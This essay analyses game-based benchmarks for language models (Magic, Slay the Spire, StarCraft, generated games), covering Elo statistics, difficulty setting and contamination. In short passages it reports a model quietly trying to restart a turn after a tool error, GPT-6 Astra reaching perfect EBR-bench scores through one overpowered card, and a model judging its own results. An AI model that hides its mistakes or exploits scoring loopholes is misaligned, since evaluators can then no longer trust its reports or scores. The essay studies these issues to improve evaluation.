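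mage-bench's stated policy is to give models no strategy advice. The prompt that GregorStocks, in *I taught LLMs to play Magic*, published at the launch mostly explains the tools, but it also tells models to play their playable cards before passing. This is often bad advice in Magic, where a player may do better to save mana for a response. The prompt also assigned each model a personality. One of them told the model to take the loss of its creatures personally and to target whoever hurt it last, which could easily make it play worse.

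### Ratings from a dozen games

mage-bench turns results into Elo ratings. According to mage-bench's *Scoring*, every model starts at 1600. After each game, the winner takes 32 × (1 − E) points from the loser, where E is the score the Elo formula predicted for the winner. Between two models with equal ratings, E is ½ and the winner gains 16 points. The four two-player formats have separate ratings as well as a combined one. Four-player games in the Commander format don't count.

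Gemini 3 Pro won the first season by beating Claude Opus 4.6 in the final by two games to one. In the second season, GregorStocks, in *LLM Benchmark Results*, reported these leaders after 214 games among 36 models, probably in the spring of 2026:

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | 1747 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 1737 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium effort | 1728 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, medium effort | 1722 |
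| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1696 |

Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. If all 214 games had two players, each model had played about 12 games on average, far too few to establish the order of these five. If Gemini 3 Pro had beaten Claude Opus 4.6 in one more game, the gap between them would have shifted by about 34 points, and Gemini would have moved from fourth to first.

Luck makes such small samples even less reliable. A model with a 60% chance of winning each game against another would still fail to win more than half of 12 games about one time in three. The decks add more luck, because models don't build their own. In Standard, Modern and Legacy, GregorStocks assigned them popular tournament decks, and wrote that models don't always understand the strategy of the more unusual ones. A model's rating therefore depends partly on which decks it received and which it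 faced. Playing more games would help, but at launch a game typically cost a dollar or more.

### The quality of play

Experienced players were not impressed by the first games. In a reply to GregorStocks, danielvinson, a former competitive player, wrote that the play in several Legacy games was too poor for any of the results to be valid. The models seemed not to understand which player should be attacking and which defending. They also never took a mulligan (exchanging a poor opening hand for a new one with fewer cards), though in danielvinson's experience at least one player does so in about 75% of Legacy games. Another commenter, chc4, noticed that models were often wrong about cards' mana costs or effects.

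GregorStocks agreed that the models played badly but replied that the benchmark only has to show which model is better. This defence is reasonable in principle, since Game Arena's checkers ratings also separate models that are far from perfect play. But the Magic ratings may reflect basic errors and trouble with the tools more than long-term planning, as with Game Arena's weakest chess models.

*KimiK2 Philo (Sultai Midrange) vs MiniMx Folksy (Orzhov Midrange)* (2026), a mage-bench game from 17 February, illustrates the problem. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax asked the tool to pass until its own turn, but the tool ran through the model's entire first turn before it could play a land. The model then had to discard a card, because it had eight in hand and the limit at the end of a turn is seven. It concluded that its opponent had forced the discard and threw away Thoughtseize, a strong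 card. The opponent, Moonshot's Kimi K2, later saw Thoughtseize in the discard pile and concluded that MiniMax's model had cast it on itself. MiniMax's model won the game despite losing a turn.

GregorStocks was improving the software quickly and acknowledged that it was still buggy. In the game between MiniMax and Kimi K2, the models often had to call a separate tool to read what a card did. Eleven days later, in Claude's game against GPT-5.2, the list of choices came with the rules of each card in hand. Both games belong to the first season, so the season's results combine games in which models received different amounts of help.

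### Counting blunders

Grading individual decisions would help because wins depend so much on luck. Chess engines do this by estimating each side's chances before and after a move. This is much harder in Magic, as the commenter qsort pointed out, because the right estimate depends on what each player knows. Two perfectly rational players can therefore both believe they are winning.

mage-bench asks Claude Opus to review every finished game instead. It marks mistakes as minor, moderate or major, which count 1, 2 and 4 points. A model's blunder index is its total divided by the number of turns. In Claude's game against GPT-5.2, the reviewer found 63 major blunders, 22 moderate and 12 minor, for a total of 308 points. In another Claude game from the same day, mage-bench's *Opus Sport (Archaeology+Speedy) vs Grk41F Heckler (Heavily Armored+Knights)* (2026), it found one major blunder, 6 moderate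 and 14 minor, for a total of 30.

Mage-bench defines a major blunder as one that loses the game or comes close to it, so a count of 63 in one game seems implausible. The reviewer also makes mistakes about the rules. In the game against MiniMax's model, it criticised Kimi K2 for choosing its own best creature as the target of its opponent's Dismember, but the player who casts Dismember chooses the target. GregorStocks wrote at the launch that the reviews were right most of the time, whereas the project's description calls them "pretty unreliable". The errors do limited damage because the Elo ratings don't depend on the reviews.

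### Playing without a rules engine: MTG Bench

The website MTG Auto Deck published *MTG Bench* on 11 June 2026. The benchmark is based on the idea that a model smart enough to play Magic well doesn't need a program to enforce the rules. The model gets tools only for handling its deck, such as drawing a card, putting one on the bottom and shuffling. It has to keep track of everything else itself, including its hand, mana, the cards in play and their effects.

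Some cards let a player look at the top card of the deck and either leave it there or move it to the bottom. In XMage, the player only makes that choice. In MTG Bench, the model has to keep track of the effect, draw the card, decide, and return it to the right place. In one example, GPT-5.5 set cards aside for an effect, failed to return them to the deck, and then reported its own mistake. In another, Claude Fable 5 used a tool incorrectly and quietly tried to restart the turn.

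GPT-5.5 at medium effort checked whether the turns were legal and gave the scores, out of a maximum of 100. The costs in this table are for each turn a model attempted:

| Model | Effort | Score | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 95.4 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | medium | 90.3 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 88.6 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | 85.7 | $0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | low | 85.0 | $0.24 |
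| GPT-5.5 | low | 84.5 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | medium | 79.6 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | medium | 68.2 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | medium | 60.9 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | medium | 60.1 | $0.03 |
| Grok 4.3 | medium | 59.7 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6 | medium | 43.0 | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 39.8 | $0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low | 26.6 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 12.8 | $0.01 |

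The scores range from 12.8 to 95.4, which separates the field as a whole very well. How well they separate the best models is less clear, because MTG Auto Deck doesn't report how many games or turns each model played. If the score were the percentage of correct turns, each model would need about 200 turns before the five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 could be clearly distinguished from chance. GPT-5.4 nano also scored eight points higher than the larger GPT-5.4 mini, and that could be a sign of large random errors.

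### A judge that grades itself

GPT-5.5 is both the top model on MTG Bench and its judge. It may favour its own way of writing out a turn, but a more basic problem is that it may have the same gaps in its knowledge in both roles. If it misunderstands a card when playing, it will probably misunderstand it when judging too, and the error won't lower its score. A model that used the same card correctly might even lose points.

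The results don't settle whether this happened. GPT-5.5 came first at medium effort, but at low effort it scored half a point less than Claude Fable 5, which would be unlikely if the bias were strong. MTG Auto Deck found that models were much better at checking a turn than at carrying one out legally. This is plausible, since the judge only has to look for errors in a finished turn. But a developer called spullara wrote in February that a judging model was wrong "a lot of the time" in a similar test without rules enforcement. GPT-5.5 may be a better judge than the model spullara used. A second model from another company, or an experienced player, could check a sample of the turns to measure how often GPT-5.5 judges them wrongly.

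This matters most near the top of the scale. GPT-5.5 lost only 4.6 points in total, so a few wrong judgments could account for much of the difference between it and a better model.

### Two different skills

mage-bench and MTG Bench use the same game but mostly measure different abilities. In mage-bench, XMage prevents illegal moves, and a model wins by making better choices than its opponent. In MTG Bench, the main difficulty is to apply the rules exactly and keep an accurate record over many steps. MTG Auto Deck mentions no opponent and describes the checks as checks of legality, so a model could probably score well with moves that are legal but weak.

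The rankings fit this interpretation, although the two benchmarks' published results have no models in common. Claude Opus 4.6 led the second season of mage-bench, and DeepSeek V3.2 was fifth. On MTG Bench, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.8 at medium effort, and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro came last. The newer models are unlikely to be much worse at strategy than their predecessors, so they more likely had trouble with the record-keeping, MTG Bench's tools or the judge.

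MTG Auto Deck argues that a rules engine would help the weakest models but wouldn't improve play overall. That may be true of a model that already makes almost no errors. For a model like Claude Opus 4.8, an engine would remove most of the errors that MTG Bench counts, and an evaluator could then see how well it chooses between legal moves. The version without an engine is a better test of whether a model can follow complicated instructions without supervision.

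These results all predate the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the two designs also leave different amounts of room for better models. On MTG Bench, a new model could beat GPT-5.5 by at most 4.6 points. mage-bench's ratings have no fixed maximum, but luck limits how far a new model can pull ahead of the current leader. If luck limited even a perfect player to winning 75% of its games against the current leader, its rating would settle only about 190 points above the leader's.

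## Setting the difficulty above the best current model

A benchmark will soon be of little use for comparing new models if the best one already scores 95 out of 100. The designer can leave more room for improvement by using a stronger opponent, a harder setting or a longer task. But a test that every model fails is no use for comparing them either, so the designer needs a level that the best current model beats some of the time.

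### Why middling win rates are the most informative

Suppose a new model is 100 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, and both play the same fixed opponent in a game without draws. Under the Elo formula, a 100-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78. If the older model wins half its games, its odds are 1 to 1 and the newer model's are 1.78 to 1, a win rate of 64%. If the older model wins 95% of its games, its odds are 19 to 1 and the newer model's are about 34 to 1, a win rate of 97.1%. The same improvement adds 14 percentage points in the first case and about 2 in the second.

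A difference of 2 points is much harder to distinguish from luck. Researchers usually want a test that reports a difference where none exists at most 5% of the time (its significance level) and detects a real one at least 80% of the time (its power). To compare two win rates p₁ and p₂ by these standards, each model has to play about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

games. The two standards determine the number 7.85, and p(1 − p) measures how much luck there is in a single result. For win rates of 50% and 64%, the formula gives about 190 games per model. For 95% and 97.1%, it gives about 1,300. Other starting points give these results for an improvement of 100 Elo points:

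| Older model wins | Newer model wins | Games needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6% | 780 |
| 20% | 30.8% | 250 |
| 35% | 48.9% | 190 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 190 |
| 80% | 87.7% | 360 |
| 95% | 97.1% | 1,300 |
| 98% | 98.9% | 3,200 |

Results are more predictable when a model wins or loses nearly every game, which reduces the number of games needed to compare two models. But the difference between their win rates also shrinks, and this has a larger effect because the formula divides the variance by the square of the difference. For a small improvement, the variance and the difference are both proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. The number of games needed is therefore proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which is smallest at a win rate of 50%.

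In the table, an improvement from a 5% win rate takes 780 games to detect, while one from 95% takes 1,300, because the first moves the win rate toward 50% and the second moves it toward 100%. A designer who expects models to improve should therefore set the difficulty so that the best current model wins less than half its games. A model that wins 20% of its games can gain about 620 Elo points before it wins 90%, compared with about 380 for a model that starts at 50%.

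A benchmark on which models score too low at first wastes games. A model that loses 25 games out of 25 could still have a true win rate of up to about 11%, so two models with that record may differ a lot in strength. Using a finer score than win or loss doesn't always help. *Leaderboard*, a page from an experimental project, ranks small language models by how much gold they collect in ten minutes of an old dungeon game. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6 all have a best score of 5 from five attempts. Rog-O-Matic, a specialised program that plays slightly better than human experts, collected 923, so the game has headroom, but the models' scores don't show which of the three is best.

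A single level also covers a limited range of strength. Win rates from 10% to 90% span about 760 Elo points, while the checkers ratings in Game Arena span 1,375. Designers therefore build a ladder of several levels. If the levels are 400 points apart, every model within the ladder's range has a level where it wins between 24% and 76% of its games. Detecting a 100-point improvement then takes at most about 300 games.

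### Using the game's own settings: SpireClimb

Using a series of increasing difficulty levels that the game's developer has already built takes the least work. The research group Epoch AI did this for SpireClimb, a benchmark it published in October 2026. SpireClimb is based on Slay the Spire, a single-player game in which the player chooses a route through a randomly generated map and fights monsters with a deck of cards, adding new cards along the way. An attempt, called a run, ends when the player dies or beats the final boss.

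Each difficulty setting, called an Ascension level, adds a handicap to those of the levels below it. Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide* lists the ten levels in the game's sequel. At level 1, stronger enemies called elites appear more often. At level 3, enemies and chests drop 25% less gold, and at level 5 the player starts with a curse. At level 10, the player has to beat two bosses in a row at the end. The original game has twenty levels, and a win at SpireClimb's hardest setting also requires killing the Heart, an additional boss.

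SpireClimb uses a computer-use harness, in which the model must click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. A model can therefore lose because it plans badly or handles the screen badly. Epoch AI chose this design because a model that does well may also be better at other work on a computer.

In its summary of the results, Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give more detail:

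| Game and setting | Models | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire, easiest | GPT-6 Astra 98% | not given |
| Slay the Spire, hardest | GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17%, others almost none | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2, hardest | GPT-6 Astra 35% | 95% |

The easiest setting can hardly measure further progress by GPT-6 Astra, since detecting an improvement of 100 Elo points would take about 3,200 runs per model. The hardest setting leaves plenty of room for the two leading models to improve, but the others win almost none of their runs there. GPT-6 Astra's fall from 98% to 17% corresponds to about 950 Elo points, more than any single level can cover. Intermediate Ascension levels would be better for ranking the models that win almost every run on the easiest setting and almost none on the hardest.

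The order of the two leaders is also uncertain. By the formula above, distinguishing a win rate of 20% from one of 17% takes about 2,600 runs per model.

Epoch AI added the sequel to check for contamination. The original is nearly ten years old, so models have learned a lot about it from their training data, whereas the sequel came out in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra won more often in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the gap between the model and top human players is a better comparison than the model's win rates alone. On the Elo scale, that gap is about 580 points in the original (win rates of 17% for the model and 85% for top players) and about 620 in the sequel (35% and 95%). If GPT-6 Astra relied heavily on what it learned about the original in training, it should have fallen much further behind in the sequel. However, the human figures are estimates, and people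 have less experience with the newer game.

### What the settings cost and how they mislead

A designer who raises a game's difficulty has to check that good play can still win. In Slay the Spire, a player can make good decisions and still lose because of the cards they draw. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, presents a specialised program that won 90 of 100 runs at the original game's hardest setting with one of its characters. The program could not see the hidden random numbers that determine future cards. A win rate of at least 80% or so is therefore possible with that character despite the luck involved, and the models' 20% is far from the limit.

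*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for the sequel. The researchers trained a separate neural network for each of six characters, over 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character. At Ascension 10 the networks won 62% to 77% of runs, depending on the character, and 68% to 80% when they could also search ahead in the hardest fights.

Developers also change their games. SpireClimb's results for the sequel come from version 0.107.1, while AlphaDefect played versions 0.111.0 and 0.113.1, so their win rates are not strictly comparable. Even small software differences can affect results. Spire Mentor, another program for the sequel, averaged 14% at Ascension 10 when its author tested it, but only 8.8% when other researchers ran it in their own software. The author's version still gave the player rewards after the first of the two final bosses. An evaluator therefore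 has to keep a copy of one version and test every model on it. Updates can also help benchmark designers. Version 0.113.0 introduced a mode called Dread, which adds further handicaps to Ascension 10 and gives them another difficulty level to use.

The difficulty setting is easy to change, but each run takes time and computation. In a run of the sequel, a language model has to read the screen and choose an action several hundred times, or about 800 times with one of the characters that Chen and colleagues tested. If a run took two hours, 190 runs would take 380 hours and 1,300 would take 2,600, although an evaluator can do many runs at once.

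An evaluator can save runs with a sequential test, checking the evidence after every run and stopping once it is strong enough. For example, a test might compare two possible win rates, 35% and 10%. A win is 3.5 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, and a loss is 0.72 times as likely. The evaluator starts at 1 and multiplies by 3.5 after each win and by 0.72 after each loss. With standard stopping rules for error rates of 5% and 20%, three wins in a row or five losses in a row from the start would be enough to decide. This saves many runs when the two rates are far apart, but distinguishing a 17% win rate from a 20% one still takes many runs.

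### Graded opponents: StarSkirmish

In two-player games, a designer can build the ladder from opponents of different strengths. StarSkirmish does this with StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game in which players build bases and command armies. The language model has one hour to write a bot, a C++ program that plays in its place as the Protoss, one of the game's factions.

The model starts with a skeleton bot that can only mine, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two libraries for simulating fights and analysing maps. During the hour it can compile its bot, play practice games and read reports on them. Its final bot is whatever is in its folder when the time runs out, so a model that breaks its code in the last minute has no time to repair it.

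*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested nine models, each of which wrote five bots. Each bot played 13 opponents, 18 times each, across three maps. Ten opponents are competitive bots written by people, and the other three are the demonstration bots. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots, from 0 to 100.

GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39, which McPheeters treats as a tie. The weaker opponents keep these scores in the middle of the scale, where an improvement is easiest to see, while the strongest leave models room to improve. GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games, or about 19 out of 270, against the three best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. It would have to gain about 450 Elo points to win half of them.

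The number of games makes the scores look more precise than they are. Each model had only five bots, which played 1,170 games in total. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5. More games would measure those five bots more exactly, but they wouldn't show how well a sixth would score. To rank the models that scored between 37 and 39, McPheeters would need more one-hour runs, which cost more than games between finished bots.

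Models can also practise against the same bots that later determine their scores. The strongest predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven best bots. This may mean that good models look for difficult opponents and learn from their losses, or that their bots are tuned to these particular opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 although it practised almost entirely against weaker bots, so practice against the strongest is not essential. Testing against a few human-written bots that no model had seen would show how well the results carry over to new opponents.

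The first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) calculated Elo ratings from games that included matches between the models' bots. It scaled the ratings so that the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust scored 100, and a bot better than Stardust could score above 100. The second version uses win rates against 13 fixed opponents, so a new model's bots can be scored without replaying other models' bots. But the new scale has a maximum, which a model reaches when its bots win every game.

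The one-hour limit also affects the difficulty. McPheeters wrote in September that the best reasoning models already benefit from more than an hour and announced versions with longer limits. The 7% is therefore evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can write in an hour, and a model given a week might do much better. However, real StarCraft bot tournaments are significantly harder than these games, which use three two-player maps.

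### Human baselines

Designers can use results from human players to check whether a level is possible and how much room is left for improvement, but these results depend heavily on which players they choose. Top players of Slay the Spire 2 win about 95% of runs at its hardest setting. Chen and colleagues also examined runs uploaded to a community website by players of all levels, who won only 11% to 20% at the same setting. GPT-6 Astra's 35% is above the typical win rate for uploaded runs and far below that of the best players, although the game versions differ. If a designer had set the maximum score at the average player's level, the benchmark would already be saturated.

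The same thing can happen with ordinary test participants. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the benchmark's levels. Experts set a higher target, but they are harder to recruit, and a few of them may not represent the best that people can do. Epoch AI's charts for EBR-bench, a test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, mark both the top and the average human participant, so readers can see which a model has passed.

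A human baseline can also change. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 language models the 55 puzzles of a programming game in which players have competed for a decade to write the most efficient solutions. The game counts the steps a program takes, the processors it uses and the instructions it contains. Reducing one count often increases another, so each puzzle has a set of best trade-offs instead of one best solution. The models had the game's manual but not the players' record board, and had 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle.

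They found 133 new best trade-offs on 18 of the puzzles, including three programs that were faster than any on record. Within days, human players had studied these programs and improved on most of them. A record board like this has no fixed maximum score, which gives models more to aim for. But a model tested in December faces better records than one tested in November, so Wincon or anyone else comparing the two has to score both against the same copy of the board. Some puzzles also have a limit set by the shortest possible program, even if nobody has proved how short that is.

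### Partial credit

A designer can also give points for progress toward a win. Partial credit can distinguish between models that never win, and it gives more information per game than a win or loss alone. On EBR-bench, for example, a model's score is the share of 21 objectives it completes.

Points for progress can reward something other than good play. In Slay the Spire, an obvious measure of progress is the number of floors a player climbs. Chen and colleagues point out that adding more cards to the deck often helps a player survive the next few fights but makes a win less likely, because the final bosses require a deck whose damage keeps growing. A model optimizing for floors would therefore learn the wrong strategy. Scores would also bunch near the top. In one group of runs Chen and colleagues cite, the boss of the third act accounted for 7% of a program's decisions but 59% of its losses,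 so most of the losing runs would have received nearly full marks.

Steps of unequal difficulty cause a related problem, for example in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of Google's model into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They list thirteen steps from bare hands to the dragon's death. The team completed eight in the first 4 hours and 17 minutes and needed 23 more hours for the other five, including about 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. A benchmark with equal points for each step would have given the team 62% after less than a sixth of the time it took to win. Weighting each step by how long it takes a skilled player would give a more even scale.

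The team won on the Easy setting and died 605 times. A designer could make the task harder by raising the game's difficulty or limiting deaths. Scoring skills separately can also reveal headroom that a single goal would not. A month after Faldor and colleagues reported that models had finished the game, a human expert still led the models in combat on KradleBench, a Minecraft benchmark from November 2026.

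Partial credit doesn't protect a benchmark from shortcuts either. According to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, a researcher who works on both SpireClimb and EBR-bench, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its EBR-bench attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The designers had 21 objectives and expert human results to judge the difficulty by, but they noticed the weakness only when a model used it. Designers can look for such weaknesses before launch by asking strong players, or a strong model, to get the highest possible score by any legal means.

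### How long headroom lasts

Epoch AI estimates that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Game benchmarks have recently saturated faster. In six months, the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire's easiest setting to winning more than 90% of runs. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found no improvement by frontier models over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. Later that year, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had improved substantially over only ten playthroughs.

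Models can go from never winning a game to winning it within months. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that in January, models using a carefully handmade harness struggled with NetHack, a dungeon game famous for its difficulty. In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness and won on its third attempt. A benchmark that counted only wins would have shown zero for months and hidden how close the models were getting. Three attempts are also too few to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would win.

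A designer can estimate how long a difficulty level will stay hard for models by converting win rates to Elo points. Suppose that "struggling" with Slay the Spire's easiest setting meant winning 5% of runs. The rise to 98% is then worth about 1,190 points in six months, or roughly 200 a month. At the hardest setting, the best model has to gain about 620 points to get from 20% to 90%. At the same pace, that would take about three months. If the models had started at 1% or 10% on the easiest setting instead, the estimate would be two and a half or three and a half months.

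This estimate depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, so six months may contain only one or two large ones. The calculation is also unreliable when a win rate is near 100%. If GPT-6 Astra's true rate at the easiest setting were 95% instead of 98%, its gain would be about 165 points smaller. The most doubtful assumption is that an improvement at the easiest setting carries over fully to the hardest. The last few percentage points may require a skill that the models haven't begun to learn, such as preparing for a boss fifty floors ahead.

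*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models and many benchmarks on one scale and uses it to forecast capabilities and detect when progress speeds up. A designer could use such a scale of general ability to estimate when future models will reach a new level, but a particular game may not follow the general trend. McPheeters found only a weak correlation (0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement) between the nine models' StarSkirmish scores and a widely used index of general ability. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at StarSkirmish but tied for fourth on the index.

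Even a rough forecast helps a designer choose how much room to leave. If models gain 200 points a month, a benchmark needs a range of 2,400 points to last a year, more than three times what a single level can cover. Slay the Spire's own settings don't provide that much. GPT-6.1 Sol needs only about 540 more points to match the top human players at the original game's hardest setting. A designer who wants more time has to add levels beyond the game's own, such as levels with new handicaps or program-generated ones.

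Harder levels should be ready before the current ones saturate, but they should count for little in the ranking while every model fails them. A designer can test the best available model on several levels, base the main ranking on those where it wins about 20% to 50% of its games, and run a few games on the next level up. The first wins there give some warning that the ranked levels are close to saturation.

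## Generating new games

Making a famous game harder doesn't help much if the models have already read how to play it well. Chess games, poker advice and guides to popular video games end up in training data. Even a set of obscure games will saturate eventually if it never changes. Some designers have therefore built programs that produce new games on demand. The idea is older than large language models. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed testing general intelligence on games as a class instead of on one particular game.

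### Contamination and the defences against it

A little practice material can raise a game score considerably. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) measured this in *Cards Against Contamination*, using a trading card game they designed to be similar to Magic. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, on 8,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 examples of strong play in the game, with comments on each move. Its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 16% to 30%, a gain of about 140 Elo points, although it had not seen the exact games in the test. Dealing new hands of a known game therefore gives limited protection against contamination, because good strategy stays the same.

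Game generators can also leak into training data. Alrashed and colleagues found traces of TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures, in The Stack, a large collection of code for training models.

Evaluators have several defences, each with a drawback. They can search the training data for test material, but few developers let outsiders see that data, and a search finds the material only after the model has trained on it. They can limit the test to material newer than the model, as LiveBench does with regular updates, but models now train on increasingly recent text, and scores from different months are hard to compare. They can keep the test secret, as ARC-AGI-3 does with some of its environments, but then other researchers can't inspect it.

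TCG-Bench, by Alrashed and colleagues, is a compromise between a public benchmark and a secret one. Two players start with 10 life points each and use creatures, spells and hidden tricks to reduce the other's to zero. The program that runs the game is public, along with a set of practice cards. The official results come from 30 other cards that the researchers keep secret. If those cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the program.

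The cards aren't completely secret. A model needs their descriptions to play, so a company that runs its model on its own servers receives them during the test. Scores from different sets of cards also may not be comparable, although Alrashed and colleagues write that replacing the cards keeps results comparable over time. In their tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the secret cards and about 19% with the public ones, against the same opponent. A new set could change scores by as much, so the researchers would have to retest older models whenever they replaced the cards.

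### Who writes the rules

A generator can protect against contamination more thoroughly by changing the rules themselves. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents gg-bench, a benchmark for which OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and a program to run each game, at a cost of $1,162. In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's total. A composite number does too, but it also gives the opponent the sum of its factors.

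Verma and colleagues discarded games that crashed or never ended. For each remaining game, they trained a specialised program by having it play against itself, and saved four versions during training. They kept a game only if one version beat another in more than 80% of their matches, and they used the losing version as the language models' opponent. These steps were meant to ensure that good play could win. This left 126 games.

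The check is weaker than it sounds, because each pair of versions played only six matches. If two versions were equally strong, one of them would still win at least five of the six more than 20% of the time, so some of the opponents may be harder to beat than the check suggests.

The reasoning models of the time, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, won between 31% and 36% of their games, while models that answered without reasoning won less than 10%. Verma and colleagues expect that stronger models will be able to write harder games, which would let gg-bench keep up with progress. As evidence, they repeated the procedure with the older GPT-4o. Only 10 of its 1,000 games survived, eight of them close copies of tic-tac-toe. This shows that o1 wrote more varied games that worked, but not that they were harder, because Verma and colleagues didn't compare how well models played the two sets.

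*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) builds games from a fixed stock of parts instead. Its generator produces two-player, zero-sum card games with betting and hidden information, a family that includes Kuhn poker. A random seed and stored settings determine the deck, the number of cards in each hand, the order of betting, any auctions, simultaneous choices or chances to look at hidden cards, and the conditions under which each of these happens. Each part has its own text, which the generator combines into a rulebook. The designer can raise a setting to make complicated structures more common.

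Parts that work separately can still combine into a bad game. The generator therefore plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if

- the players average more than ten moves each;
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner;
- more than 40% of the conditions in the rules hold almost always or almost never;
- more than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals;
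- some branch of the rules can never be reached.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Since these checks use random play, a game can pass and still favour one seat when both players are good. It can also have an unclear rulebook. Shadarevian and colleagues later found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks in their benchmark left out or misstated a detail, such as whether the winner of an auction swaps a random card. They also found a programming error that affected about 1% of matches. When they replayed the games affected by the error and those where the wording mattered most, no model moved by more than one rank.

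To catch such errors, they had another language model rebuild each game from its rulebook alone and compared the result with the original. In a trial, this method caught 66 of 68 deliberate errors. For gg-bench, Verma and colleagues instead checked 10 of the 126 games by hand and found them all correct.

### One generated game

Seed 4643 produces one of the hardest games in the GENSTRAT benchmark. Alice and Bob share a deck of eight cards: the 10, Jack, Queen and King of clubs and hearts. Each starts with 10 chips, pays 3 into the pot and receives three cards. In the first betting round, they can bet any amount up to all their chips. If both have more than three chips left, each may look at one of the other's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both then draw a fourth card and bet again, one chip at a time.

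The hand with the higher total wins. A Jack counts 11 and a Queen 12, but a King counts 13 minus a penalty of 3, or 10. A pair of Jacks earns 3 extra points. A model that plays as if Kings were the best cards, as in Kuhn poker, will overvalue hands that contain them.

Suppose Alice holds the 10, Jack and Queen of hearts, worth 33 points. Bob has three of the other five cards, so he could hold any of ten hands. Alice beats seven of them and ties with three. The rules let her look at one of Bob's cards because she has no clubs. But four of the five cards she doesn't hold are clubs, so Bob must have at least two, which lets him look at one of hers.

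Alice can't be beaten yet, but a fourth card could put Bob ahead. If she bets at least 4 of her 7 remaining chips and Bob calls, both have 3 or fewer left, and the betting ends before anyone draws. Bob could then overtake her only if he holds both Kings, since a pair leads to another round in which players can gain cards. If she bet less, Bob might call more often, but he would also get to draw. To choose her bet, Alice has to think through the later phases of a game that nobody has written about.

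### Difficulty from random play

A new game has no human ratings and no established engine, so its designer needs another way to set the difficulty. One solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which means playing a game to the end many times with random choices and averaging the results. Alrashed and colleagues use it to create opponents of different strengths. For every legal move m, the opponent plays k random games, called rollouts, that begin with that move, and computes

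score(m) = (number of rollouts won) / k.

It then plays the move with the highest score. Increasing k makes the opponent stronger because luck has less influence on the scores. For example, suppose that one move wins 60% of random games and another wins 50%. With a single rollout each, the opponent prefers the better move only slightly more often than a coin toss would, but with 1,000 it almost never picks the wrong one. The table gives the chance of choosing correctly between these two moves if a coin toss breaks ties, and the average win rate of the language models that Alrashed and colleagues tested:

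| Rollouts per move | Opponent picks the better move | Language models win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 58% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 62% | 13.1% |
| 10 | 67% | 10.7% |
| 100 | 92% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 2.5% |

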